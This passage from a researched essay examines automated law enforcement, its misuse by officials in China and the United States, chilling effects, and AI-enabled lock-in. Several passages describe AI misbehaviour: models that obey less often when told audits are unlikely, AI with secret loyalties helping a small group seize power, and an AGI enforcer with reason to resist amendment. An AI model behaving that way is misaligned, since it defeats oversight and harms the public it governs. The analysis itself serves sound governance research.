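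A threshold for the whole population also misses the people who most need a review. If a rule burdens 1 per cent of residents, the authority can punish all of them without reaching a threshold of 10 per cent. Separate thresholds for each neighbourhood, income level or ethnic group would catch more of these cases, but the authority would need to collect sensitive data about the people it punishes. An authority that does not want a review could set the threshold too high or change how it counts violations, so the duty to review works only if a court or an independent auditor can enforce it.

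## Misuse by those who control enforcement

Reviews of a rule protect people only if the authority behind it acts in good faith. Officials can turn an enforcement system against critics, minorities or people they consider a nuisance. Wrongful fines usually come from software or rules that misjudge what somebody did, but deliberate misuse works best when the system is accurate.

### How an accurate system is turned against people

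Officials choose which rules to automate, and that choice can make one group look more dishonest than another. In a hypothetical case, 500 of 10,000 benefit claimants hide earnings and 500 of 10,000 employers underpay their staff. If software catches 95 per cent of these claimants while inspectors catch 2 per cent of these employers, the state punishes 475 claimants and 10 employers. Every penalty may be deserved, but the penalty counts make claimants look almost fifty times as dishonest as employers, although both groups break the rules at the same rate.

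Officials also choose whom to watch. If two districts have the same number of offences but only one has cameras, nearly all the fines come from the district with cameras, and officials can cite those fines as a reason to install more cameras there. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

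A third route is to reuse data that people gave for another purpose, which costs little because the government has already paid to collect it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian calls AI a "surveillance ratchet" because its predictions need more data, and people are then tempted to find other uses for the data collected.

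Finally, officials can change a rule in minutes without telling anyone, by editing a list or a software setting, whereas a parliament has to publish its laws. Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* describes how engineers in the Chinese city of Suzhou altered the city's Covid-19 app at the request of local officials, who wanted to track "key populations". The officials could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe, and could easily withdraw that status. A secret rule like this can't deter people from breaking it, because they don't know what it forbids.

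### The red health codes in Henan

During the pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to enter public places or use public transport. A green code allowed free movement. A red code meant that the person was infected or had been in close contact with someone who was, and had to quarantine. Local governments set many of the rules behind the codes and supplied much of the data.

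In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors began protesting in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in late May. In mid-June, others travelling there found that their COVID-19 health codes had turned red for no medical reason. Some scanned a QR code when they arrived at Zhengzhou's railway station and could not leave.

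China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the official count of depositors who got red codes as 1,317. Of these, 446 got one after they reached Henan and scanned a venue's code, and 871 were outside the province. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that people could scan a Zhengzhou code from home. One woman in Qingdao did so and got a red code. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left the city. Another depositor found that four relatives registered at her address also had red codes.

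Like an alcohol interlock, the red code blocked the journey instead of punishing it afterwards as a fine would. It also affected people whom a police officer at the station would never have met.

The scheme became public because its victims could see it on their own phones. They compared notes, complained online and told journalists. The Zhengzhou depositor and her relatives had green codes again the day the press took up the story. The city's disciplinary authorities announced an investigation on a Friday and reported the following Wednesday that two officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had made the decision and three others had carried it out. Feng lost his posts in the party and the government. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits.

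These were disciplinary measures, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability was still to be settled. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. Three weeks later, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), more depositors got red codes, many of which turned green as soon as the depositor called the city's hotline. It is unclear whether anyone did this deliberately. In July several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch. Thornton writes that police and men in white shirts beat many of them there. The red codes had delayed the protests by a few weeks at most and drawn national attention to them. An official who used a hidden watchlist instead might have avoided the publicity.

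### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether surveillance usually suppresses protest in China. They counted 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and linked them by place and date to 28,023 contracts under which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places and periods), local agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison has the same problem as in studies of police numbers.

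The researchers got round it by using the weather. Protests are likelier in some conditions than in others, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. A statistical procedure picked out the conditions that favoured unrest from 18 measures such as rain, thunder and visibility. The researchers could then compare how much unrest the same favourable weather brought in places with more and less police AI. Where the stock of AI was average, weather one standard deviation more favourable raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was

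*0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69*

which is a quarter smaller. Where agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about a half. Cameras without the AI did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools or banks had bought.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The weather varied by chance but AI purchases did not, so agencies that bought a lot of AI may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and none of these explained the result. The estimate of a quarter is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and in some versions falls slightly short. It also combines two effects that deterrence research tries to separate. People may have stayed at home because they feared identification, or police may have found the organisers first. Beraja and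 colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

The study also found that within two years of its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Repression thus helped fund better technology, which could make such control harder to undo.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

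Democratic governments also use data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. After the Watergate scandal, in which a president's staff used tax records to harass opponents, the US Congress restricted what the IRS, the federal tax authority, may pass to other agencies. For decades the government encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax and implicitly promised to keep their information confidential. In April 2025 the Trump administration signed an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

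According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE then sent the IRS a file listing about 1.28 million people, and an automated procedure returned addresses for 47,289 of them. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's name and address, so that officials can obtain records only on people they have already identified. For about 90 per cent of the matches, the software compared only the name and a tax or social security number. It accepted any address field that contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode, and some entries read "Unknown Address".

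The White House told ProPublica that the data use was legal and would help fulfil the president's promise to deport "illegal criminal aliens". It denied that the program was a surveillance system. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, described the agreement as a way to protect taxpayer information while police pursue criminals. The courts partly agreed. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the agreement itself, holding that the tax code probably allows the IRS to share addresses in response to a proper request.

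In September 2026 the same court upheld a block on the automated procedure because the procedure did not require an address and did not limit disclosure to people working on the investigation. The government had told the trial judge that a single ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a separate evaluation by the Treasury's inspector general (TIGTA), examined the matching. TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026) quotes the evaluation's conclusions that the criteria could not match records accurately and consistently, and that ICE had not met the standards for safeguarding the data.

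ICE agents also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists its purpose as confirming identities in the field, where officers have limited information and several databases to search. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. A DHS privacy document on the Immigration Policy Tracking Project website states that people cannot decline a scan, that agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship, and that the department keeps the images for 15 years even when they match nobody.

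Biometric Update describes a report in which legal observers in Minnesota and Illinois recalled agents photographing them and their vehicles. The report also cites a lawsuit in Maine alleging that DHS used the app to intimidate people who filmed arrests. No court has yet established these allegations, but they show why a tool for confirming identity needs limits on whom officers may scan, however accurate it is.

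Sharing the tax data also weakened deterrence. An immigrant who filed an honest return became easier to find than one who worked for cash. This made complying with tax law less attractive, much as wrongful fines do, and gave people a reason to move into work that no employer reports.

### Chilling effects

When people avoid lawful acts because they fear being watched or punished, lawyers speak of a chilling effect. The deterrence model already predicts one wherever a rule is vague. Let *u* be the probability, as a person sees it, that the authorities would treat a lawful act as a violation. If they notice the act with probability *p* and the sanction costs *s*, the expected cost of the act is

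*u × p × s*

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for "alleged terrorist sympathies". Suppose a student values posting an opinion about a war at $50 and would lose $20,000 if the government cancelled their visa. The table uses these invented values to give the expected cost of the post.

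| Student's estimate that the post would count as a violation | If officials read 1 post in 1,000 | If software reads every post |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $0.20 | $200 |
| 5% | $1 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $4 | $4,000 |

Under patchy monitoring, the student posts the opinion in every row of the table. When software reads everything, even a 1 per cent doubt about whether the opinion is lawful keeps the student silent. Near-certain detection has little chilling effect on a driver who knows the speed limit, because the rule is clear. Under vague rules about "sympathies", "disorder" or "extremism", it can deter a great deal of lawful speech.

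The legal scholar Jon Penney thinks that fear of punishment explains only part of the chill. In his theory, people who feel watched and are unsure what is acceptable do what they think others expect, even where no penalty is likely. In an essay on Schneier on Security, he and Bruce Schneier list surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority as the mechanisms and argue that their effects add up. On this view the formula above understates the chill, because it gives zero whenever *s* is zero.

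In one of the best-known measurements, Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell by about a fifth immediately after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013, and then continued to decline. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a much smaller fall over the same period in Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

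Reading an encyclopaedia article is easy to give up, and interest in terrorism also changes with the news, so neither study shows how many people would give up something that mattered to them. A study by Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang gives better evidence of this. From 2008, a US programme called Secure Communities automatically checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration records. As it spread, fewer Hispanic citizens signed up for food stamps and subsidised health insurance. The government cannot deport citizens, but many had relatives who were not citizens. Alsan and Yang found the largest effect where fear of deportation was highest, and little response in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration agents.

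Surveillance may also do lasting damage. Andreas Lichter and colleagues found that parts of East Germany where the secret police had more informers still had lower trust and weaker civic life after reunification. That system relied on neighbours spying on one another, which probably harms trust more than cameras do. No one has measured chilling effects under near-certain detection with automatic punishment.

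### Human enforcers as a check

The dispute over tax data also shows how people inside an agency can resist. In June 2025 Andrew De Mello, the acting general counsel of the IRS, refused a request for the addresses of 7.3 million taxpayers because of legal deficiencies. He lost his job two days later, and people familiar with the dispute told ProPublica he had not left by choice. Several engineers and lawyers avoided working on the project, others left the agency, and someone leaked the technical blueprint. The acting commissioner had already resigned in protest, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

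The government replaced the people who refused, so refusal alone did not stop the transfer. But it delayed the transfer, and the public learned about the plan from the leak before the system was running.

Automation weakens this check because fewer people have to cooperate. Earlier requests for tax data rarely covered more than a dozen people at a time, and each came with an explanation an official could read. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges criticized the new procedure for processing records in bulk without individual review. An engineer told ProPublica that changing a single parameter could make the planned program return employers and family relationships as well as addresses. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that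 a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

The effect on secrecy is easy to calculate. If each person who knows of an improper order has a chance *r* of exposing it, the probability that *n* people all keep quiet is

*(1 − r)ⁿ*

With *r* at 1 per cent, five people have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, while 500 people have less than a 1 per cent chance. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but fear and loyalty spread through an office, so it overstates the chance that someone will reveal the secret.

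People inside the system are also an unreliable check. In Henan, three subordinates did as their superiors asked, and no objection appears in any of the accounts. Historically, police have mostly carried out repressive orders. Exceptions include Leipzig in October 1989, where East German security forces held back from about 70,000 demonstrators and the regime collapsed within weeks. Leaders who depend on many people to carry out their orders have to worry that those people will hold back.

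Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that human enforcers cause much of the abuse that citizens experience. A driver cannot bribe a speed camera, and a camera does not stop someone because of their race. Software can also record every action. Such records let the Henan investigators state exactly how many people had received red codes and an American judge put the number of unlawful disclosures at about 42,695.

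Logs help only if someone independent can read them and the operator cannot edit them. The people who run a system may also object to being its targets. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that a Chinese program called Zero Trust had searched government data for signs of corruption and caught 8,721 officials, and that several local governments had since switched it off.

### Legal limits now in force

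The European Union's AI Act sets the most specific limits. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover since August 2025. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

One of the Act's bans covers social scoring by governments or companies. It prohibits systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The first condition targets reused data, so a city could not lower someone's priority for housing because of their record of jaywalking. The ban would probably not have covered the Henan case, because officials there put names on a list without scoring anybody. European data protection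 law, which restricts the use of data for new purposes, would be the more relevant obstacle.

Another ban prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and police need approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can seek that approval up to 24 hours after they start.

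These bans leave large gaps. Police may still run recorded footage through facial recognition under looser conditions, and the Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security. Its detailed duties for high-risk systems, which cover much police software, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that fundamental rights also set limits, such as human review and freedom of expression, and warns that automated enforcement may strengthen the executive branch.

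The United States relies more on older privacy statutes, and results vary by statute and court. While the tax data remained blocked, the Supreme Court allowed DHS to reinstate a database for checking voters' citizenship before the November 2026 elections, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*.

Officials who ignore such limits are also hard to deter. Unauthorised disclosure of American tax information can bring five years in prison, but only if someone discovers the disclosure and a prosecutor is willing to charge the government's own staff. International courts are an even weaker deterrent. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, but Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention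 on Human Rights ten months earlier.

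## Lock-in: fixed rules enforced by powerful AI

A government that no court can restrain may still fall, and its rules often fall with it. Some writers on the long-term effects of AI worry that powerful enough systems could keep such a government and its rules in place. They call this lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time.

Existing law can also be hard to change. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But people enforce these constitutions, and they can reinterpret them, stop enforcing them or overthrow them. Lock-in would rule out these options as well as formal amendment.

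Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in more exactly in their essay "AGI and Lock-in" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people). They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), although he finds the word awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. He worries most about rulers who could change things and choose not to.

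### How regimes have ended

In a chapter on totalitarianism excerpted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asked whether that was inherent or an accident that future rulers could avoid. Even short-lived regimes do enormous harm. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

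Some regimes changed because a leader died. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin's death, and life in China became more normal after Mao's. Caplan therefore thinks succession decides how long such a regime lasts. AI could solve the succession problem for a ruler. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

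Today's automation only reduces the number of officials who could refuse an order. Copies of an AI police officer would never defect, and they would refuse an order only if their designers had made them able to.

Citizens also end regimes by organising. The Polish trade union Solidarity gained about ten million members after 1980, survived martial law and won a partly free election in 1989. Software that reads messages and tracks movements could find such organisers while they are still few. The Chinese study of facial recognition gives this some support.

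Rulers sometimes lose power because they misjudge the public. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, held a referendum on eight more years in power and lost by about 56 per cent to 44. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast so well that rulers would seldom make such mistakes.

Foreign rivals are the hardest threat for a totalitarian state to remove, and they ended Nazi rule in Germany after less than thirteen years. Caplan argues that rivals also weaken such a state from within, because to keep up with them it has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas, which may make those leaders lose faith in the system. He therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger. MacAskill adds that rivals would stop mattering if defence became so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another.

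A regime can last for centuries only if it closes nearly all of these routes. Suppose that each of the five has an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of ending the regime in any year.

| Routes still open | Chance that the regime ends in a given year | Time until the odds are even that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 9.6% | 7 years |
| Two | 4.0% | 17 years |
| One | 2.0% | 34 years |
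| One, with its risk cut to 0.1% | 0.1% | About 690 years |

The risk does not have to start that low. MacAskill describes rulers who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carried a 10 per cent risk of failure, the regime would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten such periods, or about 10,000 years. If the rulers halved the risk each period, starting from 10 per cent, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument depends on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk, and no known regime has done so for long.

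The first ten years could begin with a coup. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, or they could have secret loyalties. A small group could also have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* gives the example of a chief executive who uses the company's AI to plant secret loyalties. No known coup has worked in any of these ways.

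### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Some people who take near-total enforcement seriously also see possible benefits in it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He suspects that some future technology, perhaps in biology, may make mass killing about that easy. Civilisation would then very probably be devastated unless governments became far better at preventing crime and cooperating with one another.

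Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city even if it did them great harm. Deterrence would fail on these people. In Becker's choice rule, their gain *b* would exceed *ps* for any punishment *s*, even when *p* is 1, so the state would have to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments might have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave them only hours or days to react. Every country would need something like it, so he also argues for stronger global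 governance.

Identifying plotters is much harder than catching speeding drivers because plotters are so rare. If one person in a million is a plotter and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it flags a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, and worldwide it would mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people.

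His argument supports surveillance only to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He admits that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took control of it. As one safeguard, he suggests a design that works only when several independent parties agree. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

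One objection, made in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is stronger if an attack needs a team than if one person can do it alone. Caplan objects that the remedy may be worse than the risk. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating it. He acknowledged that his estimate involved guesswork, and Bostrom's one in a million is no firmer.

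### Whether some rules should be permanent

The best argument for permanent rules concerns weapons that could kill billions of people, because a ban that expires gives every country a reason to prepare for the day it ends. Permanent bans can still fail, though. The 1987 treaty that prohibited American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

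AI could make such a treaty binding in practice. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, two countries build all their military and police machines to obey the treaty, and each checks the other's machines. The checks would require researchers to understand the inner workings of an AI system well enough to verify its goals, which they cannot yet do reliably. If the checks worked, neither side would have to arm itself against a sudden breach by the other.

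Permanent rules are also appealing when they protect basic rights. Few people would want a ban on slavery to lapse every twenty years unless a parliament renewed it. MacAskill points out that leaving a society's values open to change can look reckless to anyone who fears a future fascist government. His book *What We Owe the Future* describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

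The argument against permanent rules is that people have often been certain and wrong. Most European countries once punished blasphemy, and a machine enforcing those laws forever would have locked in a view that most of their citizens now reject. Even a good ban can have harmful effects that nobody foresaw. For example, a permanent ban on nuclear explosions would rule out using one to deflect an asteroid. A system powerful enough to enforce one ban against every government could also enforce others.

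Both sides fear irreversible harm, so the breadth of the rule matters. A permanent ban on engineering pandemics leaves people free to decide almost everything else, and if the ban is a mistake, some research is lost. But if a permanent rule about who governs or which opinions people may express is a mistake, the rule itself removes the means of finding that out.

For most other rules, MacAskill prefers commitments that are explicitly temporary. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. The international satellite network Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started after five years, and the arrangement took effect four years later. Since AI may speed up events, MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount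 of computation instead of a number of years. These limits work only if the enforcing system stops when the law expires.

### What the enforcer would do with the rules

MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI authority over police and military machines. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

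The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments", yet flogging was a legal punishment when that clause took effect in 1791. The Supreme Court now interprets the clause by standards of decency that change over time. An AGI that always consulted its original version might permit flogging forever, while one that updated its interpretation could change the law without a vote.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers AI agents that use, write and enforce the law as well as obey or break it. Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become centralised and brittle, and also easy for AI agents to reshape. When many judges interpret a rule, they disagree, and higher courts can compare their reasoning. A single system would apply the same interpretation everywhere, as Robodebt did with its formula.

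Amendment is a harder problem because an AGI whose goal is to enforce the text as first written has a reason to resist any later change. In MacAskill's design, the AGI also prevents people from building police and military AI that is not loyal to the constitution. If the text includes an amendment procedure, enforcing the text should mean accepting valid amendments, but then the AGI must judge which ones are valid.

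In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. The act received the required two-thirds majority, but the government had arrested many Communist deputies and stormtroopers were intimidating other deputies. An AGI that enforced any law with enough votes would have accepted the act. One that also judged the circumstances of the vote might have refused, but it could use the same power to overrule a free parliament. Letting a human court decide whether a law is valid reduces this danger, provided the court remains independent and the AGI obeys it. A government could test that obedience by regularly amending a minor rule while people can still shut the system down.

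### AI that follows the law

A less drastic proposal is to design AI agents to obey whatever laws are in force at the time. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for requiring this, especially where AI does the work of government. Earlier legal scholars had imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI can now read laws in ordinary language and keep track of changes to them, so the requirement does not lock in current law.

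*Law-Following AI* (2025) contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their owner. A henchman avoids crimes that are likely to bring trouble, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit. It applies Becker's choice rule on its owner's behalf, breaking the law when the benefit *b* exceeds the expected punishment *ps*. The threat of punishing the owner therefore deters it only where punishment is likely, and officials often have legal immunity. For high-stakes uses, the article favours requiring proof that an agent follows the law before it is deployed.

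A law-following AI system could refuse in cases like Henan, where no one refused when officials misused the health codes. It would be less useful where the law is unclear. When American immigration officials asked for tax records, it would have had to predict that judges would probably allow the agreement to share them but block the automated matching. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents should sometimes take actions that may be illegal, and they don't require agents to obey every minor law.

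The proposal that AI follow the law gives little protection against a government that changes the law first. Under apartheid, a law-following system could have helped administer racial segregation without breaking the law. The proposal also covers only the AI's own actions and doesn't require it to police anyone else, so it neither creates nor limits near-certain enforcement.

Current models also do not follow rules dependably. In the supplier test by Okamoto and colleagues, some models, like henchmen, obeyed less often when told that audits were unlikely, although the test involved a purchasing rule rather than a law.

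### Why rulers might never switch the system off

Drivers in Scottsdale and Toronto sped up again once the speed cameras were gone. A ruler who suspended a much broader enforcement system would probably see violations rise too, and could take this as proof that people need watching. But the rise would show only that the system had been suppressing the behaviour, not whether the rule was good.

A city can switch off a few parking cameras to see what happens. A ruler who fears revolt can't safely run the same test, because even a month without surveillance might give opponents time to organise. If Tyler is right that surveillance builds no legitimacy, the test never becomes safer. This gives such rulers a motive to keep the system on permanently, even if they built it for a short emergency.

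Near-certain punishment can also make high compliance look like consent, because people may obey rules they don't support. An AGI instructed to respect the will of the people would make a serious mistake if it counted obedience as approval.

Secret ballots and anonymous surveys could supply the missing information, but people answer honestly only if they believe nobody can identify them. Constant monitoring makes that hard to believe. AI enforcement could therefore leave rulers worse informed about public opinion, contrary to what MacAskill expects. The revolutions of 1989 surprised most observers partly because East Europeans had hidden their views for decades. A heavily monitored regime might also look stable until shortly before it collapsed.

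MacAskill describes a society to which deterrence research does not apply. If rulers could design the AI systems that make up most of the population, and choose the preferences of people's children, they could produce subjects who sincerely approve of them, and would need neither surveillance nor punishment. No technology for creating such a society exists.

### What sceptics reply

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an immortal enforcer would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change. Software can in principle last forever, but it decays and its behaviour shifts. He also thinks that a central power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in would probably cause one.

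Reloading the original AGI is meant to answer the first point, since no firm can consult its founders a century later. But the original would have to judge a world it was never trained on. Learning about that world might shift its values, but without learning about it, the AGI might misjudge what it saw. Nobody has kept an AI system's goals fixed for even a few decades, so neither side has direct evidence.

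Values can last a long time without AI. According to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, Confucianism began as a fairly obscure school of thought and went on to be influential in China for over a thousand years. Scholars greatly reinterpreted it, so it is more an example of a persistent tradition than of fixed rules.

Some people who take lock-in seriously also have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this century could shape the far future, and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that MacAskill neither measures how open to change our age is nor gives thorough evidence that it is unusually open.

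The early steps of the argument have the best evidence. Surveillance technology has reduced unrest in China to some degree, automation has let agencies act with fewer people, and rulers have often tried to entrench themselves. The later steps are conjecture. They require an AI that keeps its goals for centuries, a government that removes or outlasts every rival, and rulers who never choose to change course.

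Estimates of the risk differ accordingly. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, rates it less likely than some other global catastrophes, but with great uncertainty. MacAskill thinks that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through changes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His figure covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it can't be compared with Caplan's 5 per cent estimate.
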